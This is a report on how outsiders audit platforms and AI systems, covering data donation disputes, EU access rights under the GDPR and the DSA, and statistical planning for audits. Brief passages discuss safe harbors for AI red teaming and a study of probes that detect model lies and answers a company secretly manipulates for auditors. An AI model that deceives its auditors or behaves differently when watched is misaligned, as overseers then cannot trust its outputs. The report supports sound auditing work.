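Facebook used its terms of service against two data donation projects in 2021, both times saying it was protecting privacy. It had some reason to worry, because an academic's quiz app installed by about 270,000 people had collected data on up to 87 million, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and ordered it to supervise outside developers more closely.

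The Ad Observatory at New York University was a public archive of political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. These explanations were valuable because Facebook's own ad archive left out most of the targeting information. Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter in October 2020, and on August 3, 2021, it disabled their accounts and cut off their access to its official research tools.

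Facebook said that the extension had collected names and profile links of people who had never installed it, and cited its duties under the FTC order. The researchers, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, replied that these people were advertisers, whose names Facebook displayed on the ads. Mozilla had reviewed the code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends, which largely answered the privacy concern. Two days after the shutdown, an FTC official rebutted Facebook's legal argument, writing to the company that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

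AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, was studying how Instagram ranked posts. About 1,500 volunteers had installed its extension, and early results suggested that the feed favored pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, told the group that it was breaking the terms on automated collection. Facebook also argued that the project violated European data protection law, because the feeds contained posts by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were sharing only what Instagram had shown them. It nevertheless ended the project in July and deleted the data, because it understood a reference to "more formal engagement" as a threat to sue. Facebook denied making a threat, but Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, also describe it as one. (Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch.)

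The privacy objection was stronger here than in New York because friends' posts are more personal than political ads. An auditor can still meet most of it by removing other people's details before analysis, as The Markup did with its Facebook panel. A nonprofit also has reason to give in early, because even a successful defense costs money.

In 2023 X went further and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports about hateful and false posts on the site. X alleged that the Center had scraped the site in breach of its terms and had improperly used someone else's login to a monitoring service. X sought millions of dollars for lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case on March 25, 2024, and wrote that it was about punishing the Center for its speech. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

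The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and three civil liberties groups argued in a brief in the case that a company should not be able to use a contract claim to recover losses that come solely from criticism. X's contract claim failed on much the same ground, because its alleged losses came from what the Center had published. The ruling therefore gives less protection to an auditor whose scraping has cost a company money, for instance by overloading its servers.

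AI companies also worry about security. An auditor who sends the same probing questions from 1,000 accounts looks much like a competitor copying the model, or like someone searching for a way around its safeguards. Banning them all takes less work than telling them apart.

### Proposals for a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects people who meet its conditions. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to add one for journalists and researchers to its terms. It would have let them collect data automatically and use temporary research accounts if they protected users' privacy. Facebook did not adopt it.

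Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Independent reviewers, such as universities, could decide in advance who qualified, or the company could offer a fair appeal afterward. More than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

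To the concern that malicious users would claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would apply only to people who follow the disclosure rules, and that misuse would remain illegal. Independent review should also help distinguish auditors from competitors. But the proposal mainly addresses researchers who test a model directly. An auditor who pools observations would need the promise to cover the volunteers who donate them too, because a company could otherwise suspend the volunteers and leave the auditor alone. The promise is also voluntary, so it depends on the company keeping it, and it gives nobody a right to data.

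### Access and portability under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to every user whose records auditors might pool, though it gives auditors themselves no special rights. Under Article 15, a person can ask an organization for a copy of their personal data, including conclusions the organization has drawn about them. The reply can therefore reveal part of u, the attributes the system holds for that user. The organization has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex, and usually can't charge a fee.

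Article 20 adds a right to portability, which lets a person obtain certain data in a machine-readable format and pass it on. This right covers data the person provided, which regulators take to include records of their activity, but not the company's inferences. A driver could obtain a list of trips under Article 15 or Article 20, but a fraud score only under Article 15. Portability applies only where the company processes the data on the basis of consent or a contract.

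People may use these rights for purposes that have nothing to do with data protection. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient wanted dental records to sue the dentist, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the patient did not have to give a reason for asking. The ruling matters for data donation because donors request their data to help someone else study the company.

Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. Drivers for Uber and the rival ride-hailing company Ola relied on this right in court, with support from a drivers' union and the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favor. It found that Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts with no more than symbolic human involvement. The court ordered Uber to explain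 how it used drivers' data to deactivate accounts, assign rides and set pay, and ordered Ola to provide information about its fraud scores and earnings profiles.

The companies had argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court thought refusing the drivers any useful explanation was out of proportion to those risks. Uber did not comply fully with the ruling, so later in 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000.

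The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated account blocks, according to Netzwoche's *Uber kassiert DSGVO-Busse wegen automatisierter Kontosperren* (2026). The authority accused Uber of blocking or deactivating some accounts entirely automatically and telling the people affected too little. Uber disputes some of the allegations and is challenging the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice set out what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles by which the credit agency had actually used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be sufficient. The Court suggested that it might be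 enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

That kind of answer is unusually useful for inferring a decision rule. Suppose a shop told a customer who had an expensive phone and lived in a rich postcode that the price would have been the same with a cheap phone. The statement, if true, would rule out the phone as the sole reason for the high price, without any need to find a customer with the missing combination of traits. (Companies' explanations can be wrong, so an auditor would still want to check them.)

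The Court also rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the person may see. Neither a rival nor an auditor could easily use this procedure to obtain an entire pricing model.

The right to an explanation also covers only decisions that seriously affect someone. Firing a person or refusing them credit clearly does, but ordering posts in a feed or giving an ordinary chatbot answer usually does not.

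### Stronger rights for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further for people who find work through an app, including the self-employed. Companies must tell them which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data and main parameters those systems use, and how much weight each parameter has. The US rule of 1984 required much the same of airline reservation systems. Workers' representatives can receive more detailed information and may call in an expert to interpret it. Larger companies must pay for the expert.

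Workers can also demand an explanation of individual decisions and take the data from their work, including ratings, to another service. A union with the official parameters and several hundred members' records could compare the two. Under the GDPR alone, the union would have to piece the parameters together from individual requests.

EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. A directive generally binds private companies only through such laws, so a worker's legal position still depends on whether their country has passed one and how well it implements the directive.

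### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws, would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing GDPR rights for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal had not become law by mid-November 2026, so it had not narrowed the right of access. The part of the package on artificial intelligence has passed, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, places the GDPR changes in a separate part on data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed in October on its position for the coming negotiations.

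The change could directly affect data donation. On a literal reading, a driver who requests trip records for a union's pay study is using the right for another purpose. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the European Trade Union Institute concluded the proposal would weaken all EU workers' data protection rights. EDRi objects that companies could also refuse requests as excessive, or because they presume the person already has the information.

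Companies do receive requests meant only to cause trouble or provoke a compensation claim. A formal Opinion on the proposal, as summarized by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, offers a narrower solution. It would let companies refuse requests made with abusive intent, but would not treat a purpose outside data protection as abuse in itself. This would not affect most donors' requests.

### Public data under the Digital Services Act

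The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The companies behind them must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, puts the maximum fine for a breach at 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to obtain data for studying these risks.

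| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whatever is publicly accessible on the service | Data the company does not publish |
| Who may apply | Independent, noncommercial researchers who can protect the data; no institution needed | "Vetted" researchers at research organizations |
| Who assesses the application | The company | A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator |
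| In effect since | August 2023 | October 2025 |

In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act. It fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers who applied for access under Article 40(12). The rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate archive of ads. According to Marsh and Seiling, the Commission found that X had no procedure for assessing applications during the first five months and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. The Commission also found that X turned away researchers outside the EU, although the Act does not require them to be inside it, and that the access X did grant matched a package it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month.

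Much of the dispute concerned scraping. X argued that allowing it would reduce sales of its data access and expose users to companies such as Clearview, which built a facial recognition service from photographs on the web. The Commission answered that Clearview would not qualify as a researcher and that X could still use technical checks to detect scrapers who didn't qualify. X also said that researchers could ask it for permission to scrape, and that none had. The Commission took this as a sign that X's procedures discouraged researchers from asking. It ruled that requiring advance permission was in any case an undue delay, which the Act forbids.

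The Commission's reasoning is also useful to auditors of platforms other than X. The Commission wrote that automated collection lets researchers study recommendation and advertising systems by "probing those systems and observing how they react to specific stimuli". An official channel that supplies only posts cannot replace this, because it doesn't show how the system responds to a particular user.

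X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the case is pending. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X and the Commission said it was ready to defend the case.

X has agreed to provide free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026, although its advisory board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak auditing. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

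Researchers with access to an official channel may still get a distorted sample. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a test of Instagram's and TikTok's channels. They ran sock puppet accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, saved everything the accounts received, and searched for the same posts through the official channels. Instagram's channel excluded 49.35% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and political posts disappeared about twice as often.

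TikTok's channel supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that the website sent to a browser. Many of the omitted fields recorded the company's own actions, such as labeling a post or showing it to fewer people. These omissions matter even more for inferring a policy, because an auditor would want those fields to reconstruct a ranking rule. Auditors found them only by collecting data from the user's side.

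Under its new promise, X will stop forbidding researchers to scrape public data, but Bekavac and Palmieri point out that it hasn't promised to stop blocking them. The promise also doesn't give researchers permission to run fake accounts.

Researchers may not have to rely on the Commission to enforce Article 40(12). X refused a data application from Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that wanted to study manipulation around the 2026 Hungarian elections. On February 17, 2026, a Berlin appeals court ordered X to provide the data. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, who belong to the two organizations that brought the case, write in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026) that the court recognized access as a right that researchers can enforce themselves in the country where they work. They acknowledge that other German courts need not follow the ruling. Peers notes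 that the EU's own courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA. For now, the ruling gives other researchers a strong argument, but it may be too uncertain to justify risking a small research budget.

### Vetted access to internal data

Article 40(4) could give researchers data that pooled observations lack, including records of experiments and of which model or ranking rule handled a user's request. A researcher applies to the national regulator, which checks the application and, if it approves, sends the company a request for the data. The company can ask for changes to that request if it does not have the data, or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

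The procedure has started slowly. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). AlgorithmWatch submitted one of the earliest, asking for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI-written summary. Outsiders would struggle to measure this from donated records alone, because they would need a representative sample of searchers.

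### ChatGPT's designation

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brought a generative AI service under the DSA's strictest rules for the first time. The Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, sets OpenAI's compliance deadline at four months after notification, "i.e. by January 2027", though MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gave the end of November.

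Both parts of Article 40 will then apply to OpenAI, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI must also publish an archive of the ads it has begun to show in ChatGPT. An auditor could compare that archive with the ads donors report seeing.

The meaning of "publicly accessible" data is less clear for a chatbot. Many people can see a post on X, but normally only the person who asked sees ChatGPT's answer. If answers don't count as public, Article 40(12) may offer little beyond the conversations that users choose to share. But in the X case, the Commission treated probing a system as a legitimate way to study it. By that reasoning, eligible researchers should be able to send ChatGPT a fixed set of questions automatically, even if OpenAI's terms forbid programmatic extraction. OpenAI could reply that answers it generates on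 request are not public data.

Vetted access looks more promising. A researcher could ask how often ChatGPT's router moves conversations to another model and in which circumstances, which pooled transcripts can't fully show if users don't see every switch. The request would have to concern a systemic risk, such as the effect on users' mental health, and the law firm Slaughter and May notes that confidentiality and trade secrets would limit what OpenAI had to release.

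The request might also have to involve web search, because the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, for which OpenAI reported 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the rest of the chatbot may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not yet said so.

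## How many users and interactions are needed

The usual formulas for deciding how many records to collect come from survey research and medicine, and they assume a random sample of independent observations. Pooled records are usually neither random nor independent. An auditor can adjust for repeated observations of the same person, but adding more unrepresentative volunteers does not make the sample representative.

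### Estimating one rate

Suppose an auditor expects a chatbot to refuse about 5% of medical questions and wants to measure the rate to within one percentage point. The required number of questions is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected rate, d is the margin of error and z depends on the level of confidence. For the usual 95%, z = 1.96, so n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825. If many auditors each drew a sample of this size, about 95% of them would get an estimate within one point of the true rate.

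Halving the margin of error quadruples the sample, to about 7,300. An auditor with no idea of the rate can use p = 0.5, which gives the largest sample size, 9,604 for a one-point margin. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, warns that some software requires the margin to be entered as a fraction of the rate. One point is 20% of a 5% rate, so the correct entry is 0.20. An auditor who entered 0.01 would get a sample size of about 730,000 questions instead of about 1,800.

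The formula also relies on an approximation that works badly for small samples. For instance, if none of 20 answers is a refusal, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations for fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Comparing two groups

A comparison needs enough power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For two equally large groups with rates p₁ and p₂, the number of observations in each group is

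n = (z + z′)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z′ = 0.84 for 80% power. To tell a refusal rate of 5% from one of 8%, an auditor needs 2.8² × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055 observations per group. To tell 5% from 6%, the number is about 8,150.

Groups of unequal size require more observations. If the users with the 8% rate make up only a tenth of the pool, the auditor needs about 690 observations from them and 6,200 from everyone else, or nearly 6,900 in total instead of 2,110. Recruiting more users from the smaller group is often cheaper than collecting the extra observations.

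Audits that send a chatbot the same question several times can have far too little statistical power to detect even large differences. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, includes a simulation with one model, one prompt and five runs under each of two conditions. When the true difference was large, a standard test detected it only 15% to 19% of the time. Finding no difference in an audit of that size is therefore almost no evidence that the system treats the two conditions alike.

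### Catching a rare behavior

If a behavior occurs in a share p of interactions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent interactions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Reaching a 95% chance requires about 3/p interactions. Users would therefore need about 30,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 10,000.

An auditor who has seen no cases in n interactions can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this "rule of three" as a way to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody had in a drug's trials.

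Anthropic expected its invisible safeguards to affect fewer than 0.1% of organizations. An outsider would therefore have needed records from at least 3,000 randomly chosen organizations to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. Reviewers would also have had to recognize the effect, and if they did so only half the time, the required sample would double. False alarms can be an even bigger problem. In 30,000 interactions, a 1-in-10,000 behavior should occur about three times, but a classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary interaction in 1,000 would add about 30 false cases, and someone would have to read all the flagged records.

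A developer has better options than waiting for a rare failure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) call direct sampling highly inefficient. Their method concentrates on partly written answers that seem to be heading toward a failure, but it finds them using the model's internal activity, which outsiders can't see.

An outside auditor might also be able to forecast rare behaviors from a smaller number of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce a bad answer, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they test more queries. This let them predict behaviors at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. An auditor with API access could estimate the probabilities by repeating each query, although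 very small probabilities would take many repeats to estimate.

### Why many chats from one person count for less

An auditor learns less from 50 chats by one user than from one chat by each of 50 users. The same person tends to ask similar questions, with the same settings and history, so after a few chats the auditor has learned most of what that user's chats can show about how the system treats other people.

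Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between users. If ρ = 0, a user's chats are no more alike than chats from different users. If ρ = 1, each user's chats all give the same result. With m chats from each user, the auditor divides the number of chats by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

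For 200 users with 50 chats each and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 10,000 chats are therefore worth about 926 independent ones. Recruiting more people would make the same number of chats much more valuable:

| Users | Chats per user | Design effect | Worth this many independent chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1.8 | 5,556 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.8 | 3,571 |
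| 200 | 50 | 10.8 | 926 |
| 20 | 500 | 100.8 | 99 |

One user's chats provide at most as much information as 1/ρ independent chats, here five, no matter how many the user donates. The 200 users could therefore supply the equivalent of at most 1,000 independent chats, fewer than the 1,825 needed to measure a 5% rate to within one percentage point. At 50 chats each, reaching 1,825 would take 395 users. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for people's ratings of AI answers.

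The FairFare pool in Colorado had 76,625 rides from only 45 drivers. If the correlation within drivers were as low as 0.05, those rides would be worth about 890 independent ones for estimating an average across all drivers. (That value of ρ is only an illustration.)

Pooled chats provide even less information when some users contribute many more than others. Stevenson gives a version of the design effect for this case, 1 + [(CV² + 1)m − 1]ρ, where m is now the average number of chats per user and CV is the standard deviation of chats per user divided by m. If the 200 users still average 50 chats but CV = 1, the 10,000 chats are equivalent to about 481 independent chats. Real pools can be very uneven. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a collection of ten people's conversations, two people supplied 73% of the turns, so a pooled rate mostly describes those two. The paper therefore also reports each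 rate with every person weighted equally.

*RAW* (2026) studied refusals in real chatbot logs. In its largest dataset, 92.9% of the 36,410 conversations came from IP addresses that appeared more than once. Treating the conversations as independent would have made the results look more precise than they were. When the researchers compared refused prompts only with similar prompts from other addresses, one apparent effect became too small to distinguish from zero.

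Clustering does less harm when the auditor compares two kinds of input and every user has tried both, because stable differences between users then largely cancel out. They don't cancel out when the auditor compares users of different ages, because each user belongs to only one age group.

Prompts can cluster too. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a set of school math problems in which each template has many variants. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation across draws of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score just 51% of the time. An auditor who turns ten questions into 100 by changing names and numbers has much the same problem.

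An auditor planning a study needs a value for ρ before collecting most of the data, and can estimate it from a pilot. Using 15 other questions, Qiu predicted that moving to ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured figure was 3.52. The simple design effect gave only 2.77 because it didn't account for how few templates there were to draw from. The pilot should take all the records from some users rather than a few from every user, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related test questions.

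Auditors usually calculate clustered standard errors, which measure uncertainty from the differences between users and so need a reasonable number of users. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups (here, users) and notes that with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. The MonitrLLM pilot had only 26 students.

If nobody in the pool saw the behavior, the records give no estimate of ρ. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* handles this by calculating the upper limit on the event rate at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. For 200 users with 50 chats each and no cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% if the chats are independent, about 0.3% if ρ = 0.2, and 1.5% if each user's chats are all alike.

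### The cost of searching for rules

Instead of starting with one question, auditors often have a table of user attributes and want to know which ones the system responds to. With 300 attributes, there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. If the system ignored every attribute and the auditor tested every pair at the 5% level, about 2,240 pairs would still look significant. Because many attributes overlap, these false findings would often come in groups and could look like a convincing pattern.

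The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%. Each pair would then need a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the system treats the groups alike) below 0.05 / 44,850, or about 0.0000011. Telling 5% from 8% at that threshold takes about 4,400 observations per group, only about four times the original 1,055. Finding enough people with each pair of traits is usually harder. If a tenth of users have each trait and the traits are unrelated, only 1% have both, so finding 4,400 such people would take a pool of 440,000.

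Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 44,850, the next with 0.05 / 44,849 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more permissive and aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the reported pairs below 5%, which suits an auditor looking for leads. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method to every comparison made, including those the user might have left out of a report. If an auditor tests 44,850 pairs but corrects for only the 20 most interesting, the correction is too weak.

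A held-out sample is another remedy. The auditor searches the records of half the users for promising rules, picks perhaps ten, and tests only those on the other half. The auditor then corrects for ten tests instead of 44,850. However, each half has fewer observations, and the auditor can use the second half only once.

Splitting the records by chat would defeat the purpose, since the same people would appear in both halves. Qiu made a similar mistake at first when he split the math templates within each difficulty level. Most of the questions in his pilot reappeared in the held-out sample as easier or harder versions.

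The simplest remedy is to fix the hypotheses before looking at the data. An auditor who writes down the four pricing rules for the shop in advance, along with the test and the sample size, has only four tests to correct for. Publishing a dated copy also helps if the company later accuses the auditor of cherry-picking. But the auditor may not have thought of the real rule. With enough money, the auditor can address both problems by searching one sample, publishing a short list of hypotheses, and then collecting a new sample to test them, provided the system doesn't change in the meantime.

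### Tests that allow continual checking

Pooled records often arrive over months, and checking the results every week with an ordinary test is another kind of multiple testing. An auditor who recalculates the p-value after each observation, and is willing to continue indefinitely, will eventually find a "significant" difference even if there is none, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

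Anytime-valid tests avoid this. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, explain one as a game in which a skeptic with an imaginary $1 bets that a system treats two groups differently. In each round the skeptic chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1, then sees one result from group A and one from group B. The skeptic's wealth K changes as follows:

new K = old K × [1 + λ(A − B)]

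Suppose λ = 0.5 and a result is 1 if the customer paid the high price and 0 otherwise. If only the customer from group A paid the high price, the skeptic's wealth grows by half. If only the customer from group B did, it falls by half. Otherwise it stays the same. When the shop treats the groups alike, gains and losses are equally likely, so the expected wealth remains $1 whatever the skeptic stakes. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every round and stop when K reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Eight gains in a row would be enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6.

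The game takes much longer when the difference is smaller. With rates of 8% and 5%, the best fixed stake is about 0.25, and wealth then takes about 800 rounds on average to reach $20. That is fewer than the 1,055 observations per group in a fixed-size test, but some audits would run far longer. A real auditor also doesn't know the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use a formula that adjusts it based on past results. Repeated observations of the same users are still a problem, because two customers may differ for reasons unrelated to their groups, and betting on the same pair repeatedly would eventually expose that difference. One observation per user is safest.

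An auditor who watches 50 cities can split the $1 among 50 games, one per city, and conclude that at least one city has a difference if the total reaches $20. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) reviews other ways to combine such tests.

Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor choose where to look next. They tested an AI system that extracted facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate simulation, an auditor that already knew the weak spot could prove it existed with 15 to 25 observations. Choosing observations this way is efficient for showing that a fault exists, but it can't give the system's average error rate because the auditor favors cases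 where it expects errors. If an audit finds no fault, the auditor may have looked in the wrong places.

### When more data can replace inside access

Outsiders usually can't get access to a company's model, but they can often get more data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how far data can substitute for access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied the size of the probe (a stand-in for computing power), the number of queries, and the level of access to the audited model. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's outputs. At higher levels, it received the model's raw scores, then its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times.

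One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small models. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. This is encouraging for auditors who pool observations, since many of their questions are about such differences.

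In the task on manipulated answers, the company secretly gave the auditor the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they would rank a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes with access only to the model's final predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or parameters they had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model. Detection therefore depended mainly on access to the model, but these probes judged each answer alone. Auditors who can send the same question through ordinary users' accounts can also compare the responses to check whether the company answers auditors differently.

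The third task was to distinguish lies from honest replies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Giving the probes access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised their score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with one layer and only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 transcripts. But even probes with full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, and more data often made them slightly worse.

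The fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data, so the exact numbers probably won't apply to a commercial system. The probes also learned from examples with known answers, which outsiders rarely have.

### Aggregated, incomplete and synthetic data

A company or regulator may offer outsiders data that has been summarized or altered to protect privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how much this affects audits. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health coverage among 221,702 people in New York State. They set aside 30% of each dataset for audits, compared how each model treated racial groups, and then repeated the comparison with worse data.

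Totals worked well in a simulation where a company released counts of right and wrong predictions for each group, with noise added for differential privacy. With 1,000 records, the results were unlikely to mislead an auditor at ε = 0.5 or higher. With more than 5,000, even ε = 0.05, which means ten times as much noise, gave reliable estimates. But totals cover only what the company chose to tabulate, so they are of little use for reconstructing a decision rule.

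Individual records allow more analysis and more mistakes:

- **Small samples.** When the true difference between groups was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 pointed in the wrong direction, as did 25% of samples of 500.
- **Missing attributes.** Auditors who ran incomplete records through the model got unreliable results after losing five to seven minor attributes in the parole data, and only two or three in the health data. Large disparities looked smaller than they were.
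- **Uneven gaps.** When just 1% of the values of the five most important attributes were missing, and only for the disadvantaged group, 28% of estimates fell outside the range that complete data gave.
- **Synthetic data.** Artificial records meant to resemble the real ones hid disparities. One generator, PrivBayes, produced data that suggested equal treatment however unequal the model was.

Zaccour and colleagues also simulated auditors who had people's records and real outcomes but not the model's predictions, which can happen with donated data. These auditors had to train a copy of the model. For the parole data, reliable estimates would have required about 160% more records, even though the auditors knew the type of model and its settings.

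*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a summary for general readers, concludes that a worrying disparity deserves attention even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data tend to hide disparities. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but in the researchers' simulations, the audit exaggerated the disparity when the model treated the groups about equally and values were missing mainly for the disadvantaged group. An auditor should therefore compare the rates of missing data in each group before interpreting a difference between them.

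## Correcting for who takes part and who reports

Volunteers' records can mislead an auditor because only some users join a study, those who join choose which interactions to share, and bad experiences often prompt reports. Standard survey methods can correct for differences in who joins if the auditor knows how volunteers differ from other users. These methods help much less when the behavior under study leads people to join or to submit records.

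### Joining, sharing and reporting

Most people who are asked for their data don't provide it. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* describes a study in which researchers asked 2,318 Germans for their records from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook or Instagram, and paid €5 for the first platform and €3 for each further one. Of those asked, 297 (12.8%) donated, and 68% of those donors gave nothing in a second round six months later.

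Donors also tend to differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI were more likely to donate their chats if they were single or had used it for longer. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) asked over 900 German Facebook users for two sets of records. About 80% were willing, but only around a third of those succeeded in donating, and people who trusted Facebook were less likely to succeed. This is a worry for auditors, since some users may distrust a company because of how its system treated them.

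The way researchers recruit people affects what they see. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 300 paid donors with WildChat, a collection of conversations from a chatbot service whose users knew that their chats would be shared. Even among people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, the donors averaged 6.0 exchanges per conversation and the WildChat users 2.6. A fault that appears only late in long conversations would therefore look much rarer in WildChat. (The two groups used different services, so who joined may not be the whole explanation.)

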